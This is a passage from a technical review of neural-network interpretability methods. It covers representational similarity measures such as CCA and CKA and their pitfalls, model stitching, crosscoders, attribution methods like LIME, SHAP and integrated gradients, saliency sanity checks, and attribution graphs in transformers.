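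A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934, while their correlation with the input patterns was only 0.232 for one encoding and 0.333 for the other. The correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on each sample's position in a list was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. These results are good evidence that the number of units hardly mattered once a network had enough to learn the task, but much weaker evidence that networks with very different inputs reach the same representation. Later papers usually cite a longer version published in 2000.

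Neuroscientists had a similar problem, because no unit in a model corresponds to a particular cell or point in a brain scan. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed making a table for each system of how differently it responds to each pair of stimuli, then comparing the tables. They used this method to relate brain scans of people looking at objects to computational models, and tested the results with randomisation. Others have since used it to compare speech networks with auditory cortex. The core calculation is close to Laakso and Cottrell's, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues presented it as building on older work on similarity in psychology and mathematics, so it isn't a rediscovery.

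Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such scores can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For example, if every animal in a set of photographs has fur and no vehicle does, a network that detects fur and a network that detects body shape could produce very similar tables. The networks would differ on a photograph of a hairless cat, but the comparison would reveal this only if the set included one.

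### Matching units in "Convergent Learning"

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared individual units instead. They trained four versions of AlexNet from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. They correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The second used each partner only once and maximised the total correlation.

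Many units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, but 17 per cent of those in the first convolutional layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth. Pairing the units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same result.

A unit can lack a partner in another network even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth without a partner. To test for such differences, they predicted each unit from a weighted combination of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 units predicted each unit fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second.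 In deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers didn't know why. The 92 per cent could therefore reflect different features, or shared features in a form that their methods missed.

"Convergent Learning" (2015) concluded that networks share some features as single units and others as small groups of units that span the same subspace with different axes. Five years before "Zoom In", it also asked whether units with several functions, such as responding to both wheels and faces, are useful and therefore appear consistently across networks, or are only flaws in a particular network. It also suggested comparing different architectures and following features through training.

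### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method, compares weighted combinations of units. It finds one combination from each network so that the two are as highly correlated as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For A and C, CCA gives two correlations of 1, because rescaling a unit doesn't affect a correlation.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, kept only the directions of greatest variation in each layer, enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance, before applying CCA and averaging the correlations. In a layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 most important directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of them. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input mostly settled first. This finding addresses Li's question about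 training. The verdict is "extended" because Raghu and colleagues cite Li and add a measure for whole layers.

A plain average gives every retained direction the same weight, although some contribute little to the layer. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced it with a weighted one:

distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ,  with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

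Here ρᵢ is the i-th correlation, hᵢ lists the values of the i-th combination over all inputs, and zⱼ lists the activity of unit j over the same inputs. A combination that accounts for more of the layer's activity therefore gets more weight.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) to compare five networks trained on correctly labelled photographs with five trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks with correct labels became more alike, while the memorising networks were no more like each other than like the networks with correct labels. Wider networks were also more alike than narrower ones. Across groups of different widths, test accuracy was higher where PWCCA distance was smaller, with a correlation of −0.96. Extra width could produce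 both, so this doesn't show that similarity causes accuracy.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found a basic problem with CCA. Its scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, such as the stretching that turns A into C. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, such a transformation can turn it into any other layer that meets the same conditions, so every such layer gets the same score, whatever it represents. Some convolutional layers are large enough for this to matter, with more units than their training set has images.

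They argued that the sizes of directions also carry information. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar directions of greatest variation, and distances between activation vectors are useful in other tasks. They therefore proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one input's activation vector in the first network, and the corresponding row of Y is the same input's vector in the second. We first subtract each unit's average activation across the inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum, over every pair of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other. So CKA compares relations between inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell did.

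For A and C, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(16² + 4²) = 16.49. YᵀY has 4 and 16 on its diagonal, so it has the same size. YᵀX has two entries of 8, whose squares add up to 128. CKA is therefore 128 / (16.49 × 16.49) = 0.47. For A and B, CKA is 1, because it doesn't change when you reorder or rotate the units, reflect the space, or multiply all activity by one positive number. Stretching only some directions generally changes it.

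| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of units with the same number | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation of best-matched units | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of distances | 1 | −0.16 |
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |

Nobody knows in advance how similar the representations in two real networks are, so Kornblith and colleagues devised a test for similarity measures. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, a good measure should give its highest score to the same layer in another. Choosing a layer at random would succeed about a tenth of the time.

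| Measure | Layers matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

This is strong evidence that the CCA measures miss something that CKA detects in convolutional networks. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance. The test is also limited in scope, since a measure could pass by detecting anything that changes reliably with depth.

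With CKA, the group found that networks trained on two different collections of photographs had similar early layers but different later ones. In a very deep network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that those layers added nothing. Wider networks were again more alike, so the 2018 finding about width held even though PWCCA had failed the layer test.

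Centered kernel alignment (CKA) extended earlier work. Kornblith and colleagues cite Laakso and Cottrell, Li, and the neuroscience work, and they note that linear CKA is equivalent to statistics published in 1951 and 1976. Their main addition was the layer-matching test and its results.

### Joining two networks together

Similar distances don't guarantee that one network can use another's activity. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested this directly by joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. They placed a trainable "stitching layer" between them:

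output = later layers of network 2 (E(early layers of network 1 (image)))

E, the layer that joins the two networks, is a bank of linear filters. The researchers keep both networks fixed and train only E to classify images correctly. If the combined network, which they called a "Franken-CNN", performs as well as the original, the two representations count as equivalent. E must be simple, because a powerful enough layer could do much of the classification itself. Li and colleagues compared their sparse mapping to this method, although theirs predicted the second network's activity instead of the correct answer.

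Yamini Bansal and colleagues revived stitching in 2021 to compare networks trained in different ways, so the method counts as "continued". *Model Stitching* (2023) then reported that a layer from one network worked well when stitched in place of any layer from a proportionally earlier stage of another. This is puzzling because, according to most accounts of vision networks, each layer discards some detail about the image. Networks may retain more detail than people assumed, or the stitch may need only to produce activity that leads to the right class. For example, if a late layer already represents "dog", the stitch could turn this into the early-layer activity that a typical dog photo would produce, without recovering the particular photograph. High accuracy after stitching therefore shows that one representation can replace another for that task, but not that they contain the same information.

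### How CKA can mislead

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also report a large difference where the network's behaviour hasn't changed. They started with two identical sets of activation vectors and moved part of one set further and further in a fixed direction. If the smaller part contains a share ρ of the inputs, CKA approaches

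ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s × √d

Here m is the average original vector of the smaller part, s is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and d estimates how many dimensions those vectors effectively use. If we move only the lorry in network A, CKA between the original and altered versions falls from 1 to 1/3 × 5/5 × √1.47 ≈ 0.40. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier whose original vector had average length, CKA falls to about 0.001.

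The next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. CKA also fell when the researchers moved two classes apart in a way that let the same linear classifier separate them with the same margin. Their formula describes an extreme shift, but large outliers occur in practice. In 2021, Thao Nguyen and colleagues reported that many later layers of very large networks look alike under CKA, and a year later they found that a few dominant inputs caused this similarity.

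CKA can also miss changes that matter. Davari and colleagues report that Frances Ding's group found it hardly responded when low-variance directions were removed, even when probes became much less accurate. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, also points out that common measures disagree about whether networks with different starting weights learn similar representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, tracked differences in function better than CKA or PWCCA.

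CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activity when units far outnumber inputs. The random activation vectors are then nearly perpendicular to one another and similar in length, so both networks seem to arrange the inputs in the same way. Most of the agreement comes from the dot product of each input's activation vector with itself, and a corrected version of CKA removes those terms.

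Noise in only one of the networks has the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except for a lot of irrelevant activity, spread over many dimensions, in one of them. CKA is then at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared part and P is the number of inputs. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1, even though a linear probe could ignore the noise.

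Saphra and Wiegreffe connect these problems to earlier criticism of word vectors, whose geometry depends heavily on how common a word is. They think this criticism is still relevant to similarity measures.

### Universality in language models

Olah and colleagues cited Li's paper in "Zoom In", but noted that units can be highly correlated without representing the same feature. For example, a fur detector and a dog detector would often be active together. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature first and then look for it in other networks, as Olah's group had begun to do with curve detectors. Their claim about universal features continued Li's work. Their claim about universal circuits was new, because Li had matched the activity of units and not the algorithms in the weights between them.

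*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had already found evidence that networks can learn the same task but represent it differently. It compared recurrent networks with different architectures on three simple tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied unit matching to language models in 2024. They correlated neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons counted as universal, meaning that neurons in the other models were active on the same text. To rule out chance matches among so many candidates, they compared each neuron's best correlation with the correlations it reached after a random rotation of the other model's neurons, a control that Li's study lacked. Many of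 the universal neurons had simple interpretations, such as responding to a token's position or to words that begin with a certain letter. The verdict is "extended". Despite the low percentage, the models could share more features along directions that combine several neurons, as Li's networks did.

In the same year, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Barez and colleagues group this hypothesis with universality among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, but universality concerns particular features and circuits, whereas Huh's group compared how whole representations arrange the same inputs.

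For each input, Huh and colleagues found the nearest neighbours in both networks and measured what fraction were the same. With one neighbour per input, networks A and B in the example would score 1, and A and C would score 0. On pictures paired with captions, more capable language models agreed more closely with vision networks, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours among about 1,000 pairs, unrelated networks would score roughly 0.01 by chance, so the agreement was real, but most neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether to read 0.16 as strong agreement obscured by noise or as poor agreement.

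Comparing images with text was a larger step than Li's comparison of AlexNet with itself, although Laakso and Cottrell had already asked whether networks with different "sense organs" represent things alike. Huh's proposal that representations converge as models improve goes beyond both earlier studies. It counts as "extended" because it openly builds on earlier comparisons of networks.

Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate vectors between text-embedding models without any examples of the same text in both, reaching cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the true vectors. This strongly supports the idea that models trained on text share structure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that two vision models can look similar on one collection of images and less so on another. How well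 similarity on one collection predicted similarity on another depended more on the models' training objectives than on their architecture or size.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence came from the similarity measures. Larger networks tend to get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, much like the bias in CKA. They corrected for this by shuffling how inputs were matched between the two networks and recomputing the scores. After the correction, the convergence seen with measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but measures of which inputs were neighbours still showed agreement between networks. The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is therefore stronger for local groupings than for a single shared geometry.

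### One dictionary for several models

Similarity scores don't identify what two networks share. A researcher could train an SAE on each and match the dictionary entries, but some mismatches would then come from the training of the SAEs. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, which learn one set of coefficients for both models:

x₁ ≈ D₁a,  x₂ ≈ D₂a

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two models' activation vectors for the same text. Each entry has a direction in D₁ for the first model, a direction in D₂ for the second, and one coefficient in a. If both directions are long, the entry describes something the models share. If one direction has a length near zero, the entry seems to belong only to the other model. This returns to Li's question about which features two networks share, but for directions instead of units.

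In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues tested crosscoders on a language model before and after training for conversation. They found that many entries that seemed to belong only to the conversational model also described activity in the original. The usual sparsity penalty partly caused this error, because it can shrink a direction to zero in one model even when the feature is present there. Fixing the average number of active entries per input across a batch greatly reduced the problem, and the remaining entries included more that were specific to conversation, such as ones for false information and refusing requests.

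## Explaining one prediction with a local linear model

Similarity scores and crosscoders describe a network's activity over a whole collection of inputs. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a network needs something narrower, namely which parts of this patient's record led to this output. Attribution methods provide it as a weighted sum. A function f may be far too complicated to read, but near one input x₀ it often behaves almost like

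f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

Each xᵢ is one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood-pressure reading, and wᵢ is its weight. The methods differ in how they choose the weights and what they compare the input with.

### Gradients

The most direct choice of weights is the gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a prediction as

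w = ∇p(x₀)

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. They wrote that earlier methods ranked inputs by their importance for a whole dataset, and that only decision trees explained individual cases. One of their examples was a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by the size of its petals and sepals. A ranking for the whole dataset could establish only that petals matter. The gradients gave a different reason for each species: *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones.

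That classifier gave each flower the most common label among the nearest known flowers, so it had no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to its predictions and took the gradient of the approximation. They also pointed out that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is flat, a problem that several later methods tried to solve.

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed the same kind of gradient for an image network. One backward pass gives the derivative of the class score S_c with respect to every number in the image I, and for each pixel they kept the largest value among its colour channels:

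M = max over colour channels of |∂S_c/∂I|

Unlike activation maximisation, a saliency map uses a single gradient and leaves the photograph unchanged.

To test whether the maps locate the right object, Simonyan and colleagues entered a contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs. They treated the top 5 per cent of pixels in the map as object and the lowest 30 per cent as background, then used a program that separates regions by colour to assign the rest. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on the objects' locations as well as their names. The result is good evidence that the maps locate the object, but it doesn't show which aspects of the object the network used. Simonyan and colleagues cite Baehrens and apply the method to a new kind of network, so the verdict is "extended".

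### Relevance propagation

A gradient describes what a small change would do. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to know how much each pixel had contributed to the score that the network actually gave. Their method treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the layers, keeping the total the same in each. Every unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

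share of unit i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. Suppose unit k has a relevance of 6 and receives 4 and −1 from two units. These inputs sum to 3, so the two units' shares of the relevance are 8 and −2, which add up to 6.

More than one rule keeps the total constant. Bach and colleagues gave an example that assigns every pixel the same sign as the output, even pixels that count against the class. Their preferred formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If unit k receives 4 and −3.9, the shares are 240 and −234. A common remedy is to add a constant ε to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the final layer of networks that classify images of tissue. In the example above, this reduces the shares to 21.8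 and −21.3, but they then add up to about 0.5 instead of 6, so most of the relevance is lost.

The group also described a gradient-based version. It expands f around a nearby image x₀ on the decision boundary, where f(x₀) = 0. Many images meet that condition, and the explanation depends on which one the researcher picks.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did without the network's internals altogether. To explain why a classifier put a text in a certain class, their method, LIME, deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened text, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words remain. For a photograph, it greys out patches instead. The linear model g minimises

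Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original input x are kept in z. The factor π gives more weight to altered inputs close to x. D measures the distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Limiting the number of nonzero weights in the linear model keeps the explanation short.

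In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one message relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that its accuracy did not reveal.

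Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. A list of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model is responding to a property of the whole image. And if the model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear explanation will fit it. They thought weighting by distance made LIME fairly robust to the random choice of deletions, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the linear model introduces uncertainty that users shouldn't ignore.

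Baehrens et al. had already trained a second model to imitate a classifier, using the classifier's own predictions as training data. LIME's imitating model is simpler and applies to a single input. Ribeiro et al., who introduced LIME, cite the earlier paper, so LIME counts as an extension of that work.

### Integrated gradients and SHAP

A strange explanation can come from a faulty method or from a network that behaves strangely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wrote in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an experiment that separated the two. They therefore started from properties that any good method should have. For example, if an input differs from a baseline in only one part, and the output differs too, the method must give that part some credit.

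The plain gradient breaks this rule in a network with one hidden ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x between 0 and 1, the output equals x. Above 1, the ReLU unit is off and the output stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so x gets no credit, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

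IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1. In general, the credits from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The two methods disagree because one measures the effect of a small change at x = 2, which is zero, and the other measures the effect of moving from 0 to 2, which accounts for the whole output. The second result depends on the baseline, since starting from 1.5 would give a credit of 0. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the baseline. A black pixel then gets no credit, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

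Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, relevance propagation and four other methods all explain a prediction in the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢz′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. They proved that only one choice of the credits φᵢ has three properties. The credits add up to the output, missing parts get none, and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much in every combination, its credit doesn't fall. That choice is the Shapley value from game theory:

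φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the size of the set, M is the number of parts, and v(S) is the output expected from the parts in S alone. The value for part i is the average change in the output from adding part i, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates these values.

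SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compared them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute with one ReLU unit as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time. Raising either alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever rises second gets full credit, and averaging the two orders gives each a half. They called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

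SHAP's attributions are also unique only once v(S) has been defined, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice affects the result. Suppose a loan model outputs an applicant's standardised income, x₁, and ignores house size, x₂, but the two standardised values are equal for every applicant. Both average 0, and one applicant scores 1 on both. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that match the known features. Knowing the house size then reveals the income, so v is 1 for either feature alone, and each gets a credit of 0.5, even though the model ignores house size. If we instead fill in missing features independently, as many practical versions do, house size gets no credit, because the model doesn't use it.

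Lundberg and Lee also connected SHAP to LIME by showing that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when each altered input is weighted by (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where M is the number of parts, s is the number present, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from M. For four parts, the weight is 0.25 when one or three are present and 0.125 when two are. Inputs with nearly everything missing therefore count as much as inputs with nearly everything present, whereas LIME gives the most weight to inputs close to the original.

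Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients matches a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Lundberg and Lee cite earlier uses of Shapley values in machine learning, and report that they found an econometric equivalent of their regression while writing the paper. The verdict on both methods is "extended".

### Randomising the network's weights

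By 2018 researchers could choose among many kinds of saliency map, and often judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top layer down, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. For Inception v3, a descendant of InceptionV1, this took 17 stages.

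They compared maps in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixels with and without their signs. The results were:

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | The signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

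Grad-CAM adds up the activity maps in the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU unit only if both the unit's activity and the returning signal are positive, which tends to produce clean, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two results.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the images, then trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from integrated gradients changed sign in places but kept the shape of the digit, so a person could easily have taken them for valid explanations.

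Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. They explained the resemblance using a small network with one layer of ReLU units and a 3 × 3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is uniform. At the edge of a wing, the pattern differs, so the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are.

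Another reason integrated gradients preserves outlines is that it multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and that difference contains the picture itself. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit stays at zero even if the gradients are pure noise.

A plausible map no longer counted as evidence that a method works. The test had a precedent in Alain and Bengio's probes on untrained networks, which Adebayo and colleagues cite.

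### Does the test depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good explanation of a trained network should highlight it, and an explanation of a random network may highlight it too because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be weak evidence about the method. Many ImageNet photographs have the same drawback because they show one object in the centre.

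They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on features that a random network would not favor. In one task, half the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect the damage. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for the trained and random networks. On the joined images, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both halves.

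This disproves the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the maps that failed any more informative. On an ordinary photograph, the method would still produce nearly the same picture from an untrained network as from a trained one, so the picture can't show what training contributed. Yona and Greenfeld also relied mostly on judging example maps by eye, which Adebayo's group had warned against. They accepted the principle behind the test but concluded that it may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

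The type of data also matters. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ from integrated gradients. On photographs, the maps now looked random after the weights in three layers were randomized, and a measure of their structural similarity to the originals fell by almost half. On text, a version of BERT passed the test with or without the factor. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the credits for these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative credits largely cancelled, so the scores did not show the outline of the input.

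### Why the circuits programme kept its distance

These failures were recent when Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency methods. But even a flawless saliency map would not have met the aims of "Zoom In". For a photograph of a car, it might highlight the windows and wheels, but it wouldn't show that a unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, or which earlier units detect those parts. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 survey, which describes attribution as a way to find the inputs that matter but not the computations that connect them to the output.

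They add that the distinction is less clear when researchers apply attribution to internal activity instead of pixels. Attribution patching does this, and like a saliency map, it works poorly where the gradient is near zero. Relevance propagation may help. In 2024, AttnLRP adapted it to transformers, whose attention and normalisation the 2015 formula did not cover. In 2025, RelP combined relevance propagation with attribution patching.

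Relevance propagation could improve on the gradient for the saturated unit from the discussion of attribution patching. Removing the unit that feeds it lowers the output by 0.946, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.053. The formula of Bach and colleagues assigns all the relevance, 0.993, to the feeding unit because no other unit contributes, and this is within 5 per cent of the true effect. If the bias of −3 also receives a share, however, the feeding unit's relevance becomes 0.993 × 8 / (8 − 3) = 1.59, which is far too high. Relevance propagation can therefore avoid the error that the flat region causes in the gradient, but its result still depends on the choice of rule.

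### Attribution graphs

A network made only of weights and ReLU units is linear as long as the same units stay on. In a transformer, attention and normalisation also multiply activations by amounts that depend on other activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence by freezing those amounts at their values for one prompt.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one. The transcoder replaces the model's MLPs. On its own, the best version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For any single prompt, the researchers then fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt, and added a correction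 for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result matches the original model's output exactly, and the total input hₜ to each feature t is a plain sum of contributions:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ,  hₜ = Σₛ Aₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of hₜ with respect to aₛ, with the frozen parts treated as constants. Each contribution is a gradient multiplied by an input, the same calculation as in the 2010s, but between two internal features. An attribution graph shows the contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

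The attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, contains one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size, which combine to give 95. A saliency map could at most have highlighted 36 and 59. Attribution graphs are not a rediscovery of saliency maps, because they include claims about intermediate steps, which saliency maps lack.

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs on models with public weights. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), states that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, reports that researchers from five organisations have collaborated to replicate and extend the work.

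### Which weaknesses remain

Multiplying by a feature's activity compares the feature with a baseline of zero. That baseline is still a choice, but it is less arbitrary for transcoder features than for pixels. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, so a given feature is usually at zero. In an image, a pixel value of zero means black, which is as much a part of the image as white.

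The substitute model built by Ameisen and colleagues has the same restriction to one input. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. To look beyond single prompts, they also studied the weights between features directly. Many of the largest weights had no effect because they linked features that are never active together. When they limited the analysis to features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the remaining connections were readable.

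The biggest improvement on saliency maps is that researchers can test the graph's arrows by changing features inside the original model. In the addition example, the team reversed the activity of the features for the last digit of 36. The model answered 98, so the last digit was wrong but the approximate size was still right. The 8 suggests that the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change in these tests, but not how it would change.

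Across many pairs of features, the influence the graphs assign had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and the differences grew over later layers, so short paths in a graph deserve more trust than long ones.

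These tests miss part of the model's computation, because the graphs show what information attention moves but not why. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the graph assigns the word "National" hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Their perturbation experiments also kept attention fixed, so they could not have detected this effect.

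## Extracting automata and dynamics from recurrent networks

In the early 1990s, researchers tried to explain a recurrent network's behaviour on every input it could receive. An attribution graph, a later method, explains one output of a model with billions of weights. The earlier researchers could attempt a complete explanation because their networks were tiny and because they knew the grammars behind the training data, which let them recognise a correct one.

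### Following a sentence through the hidden layer

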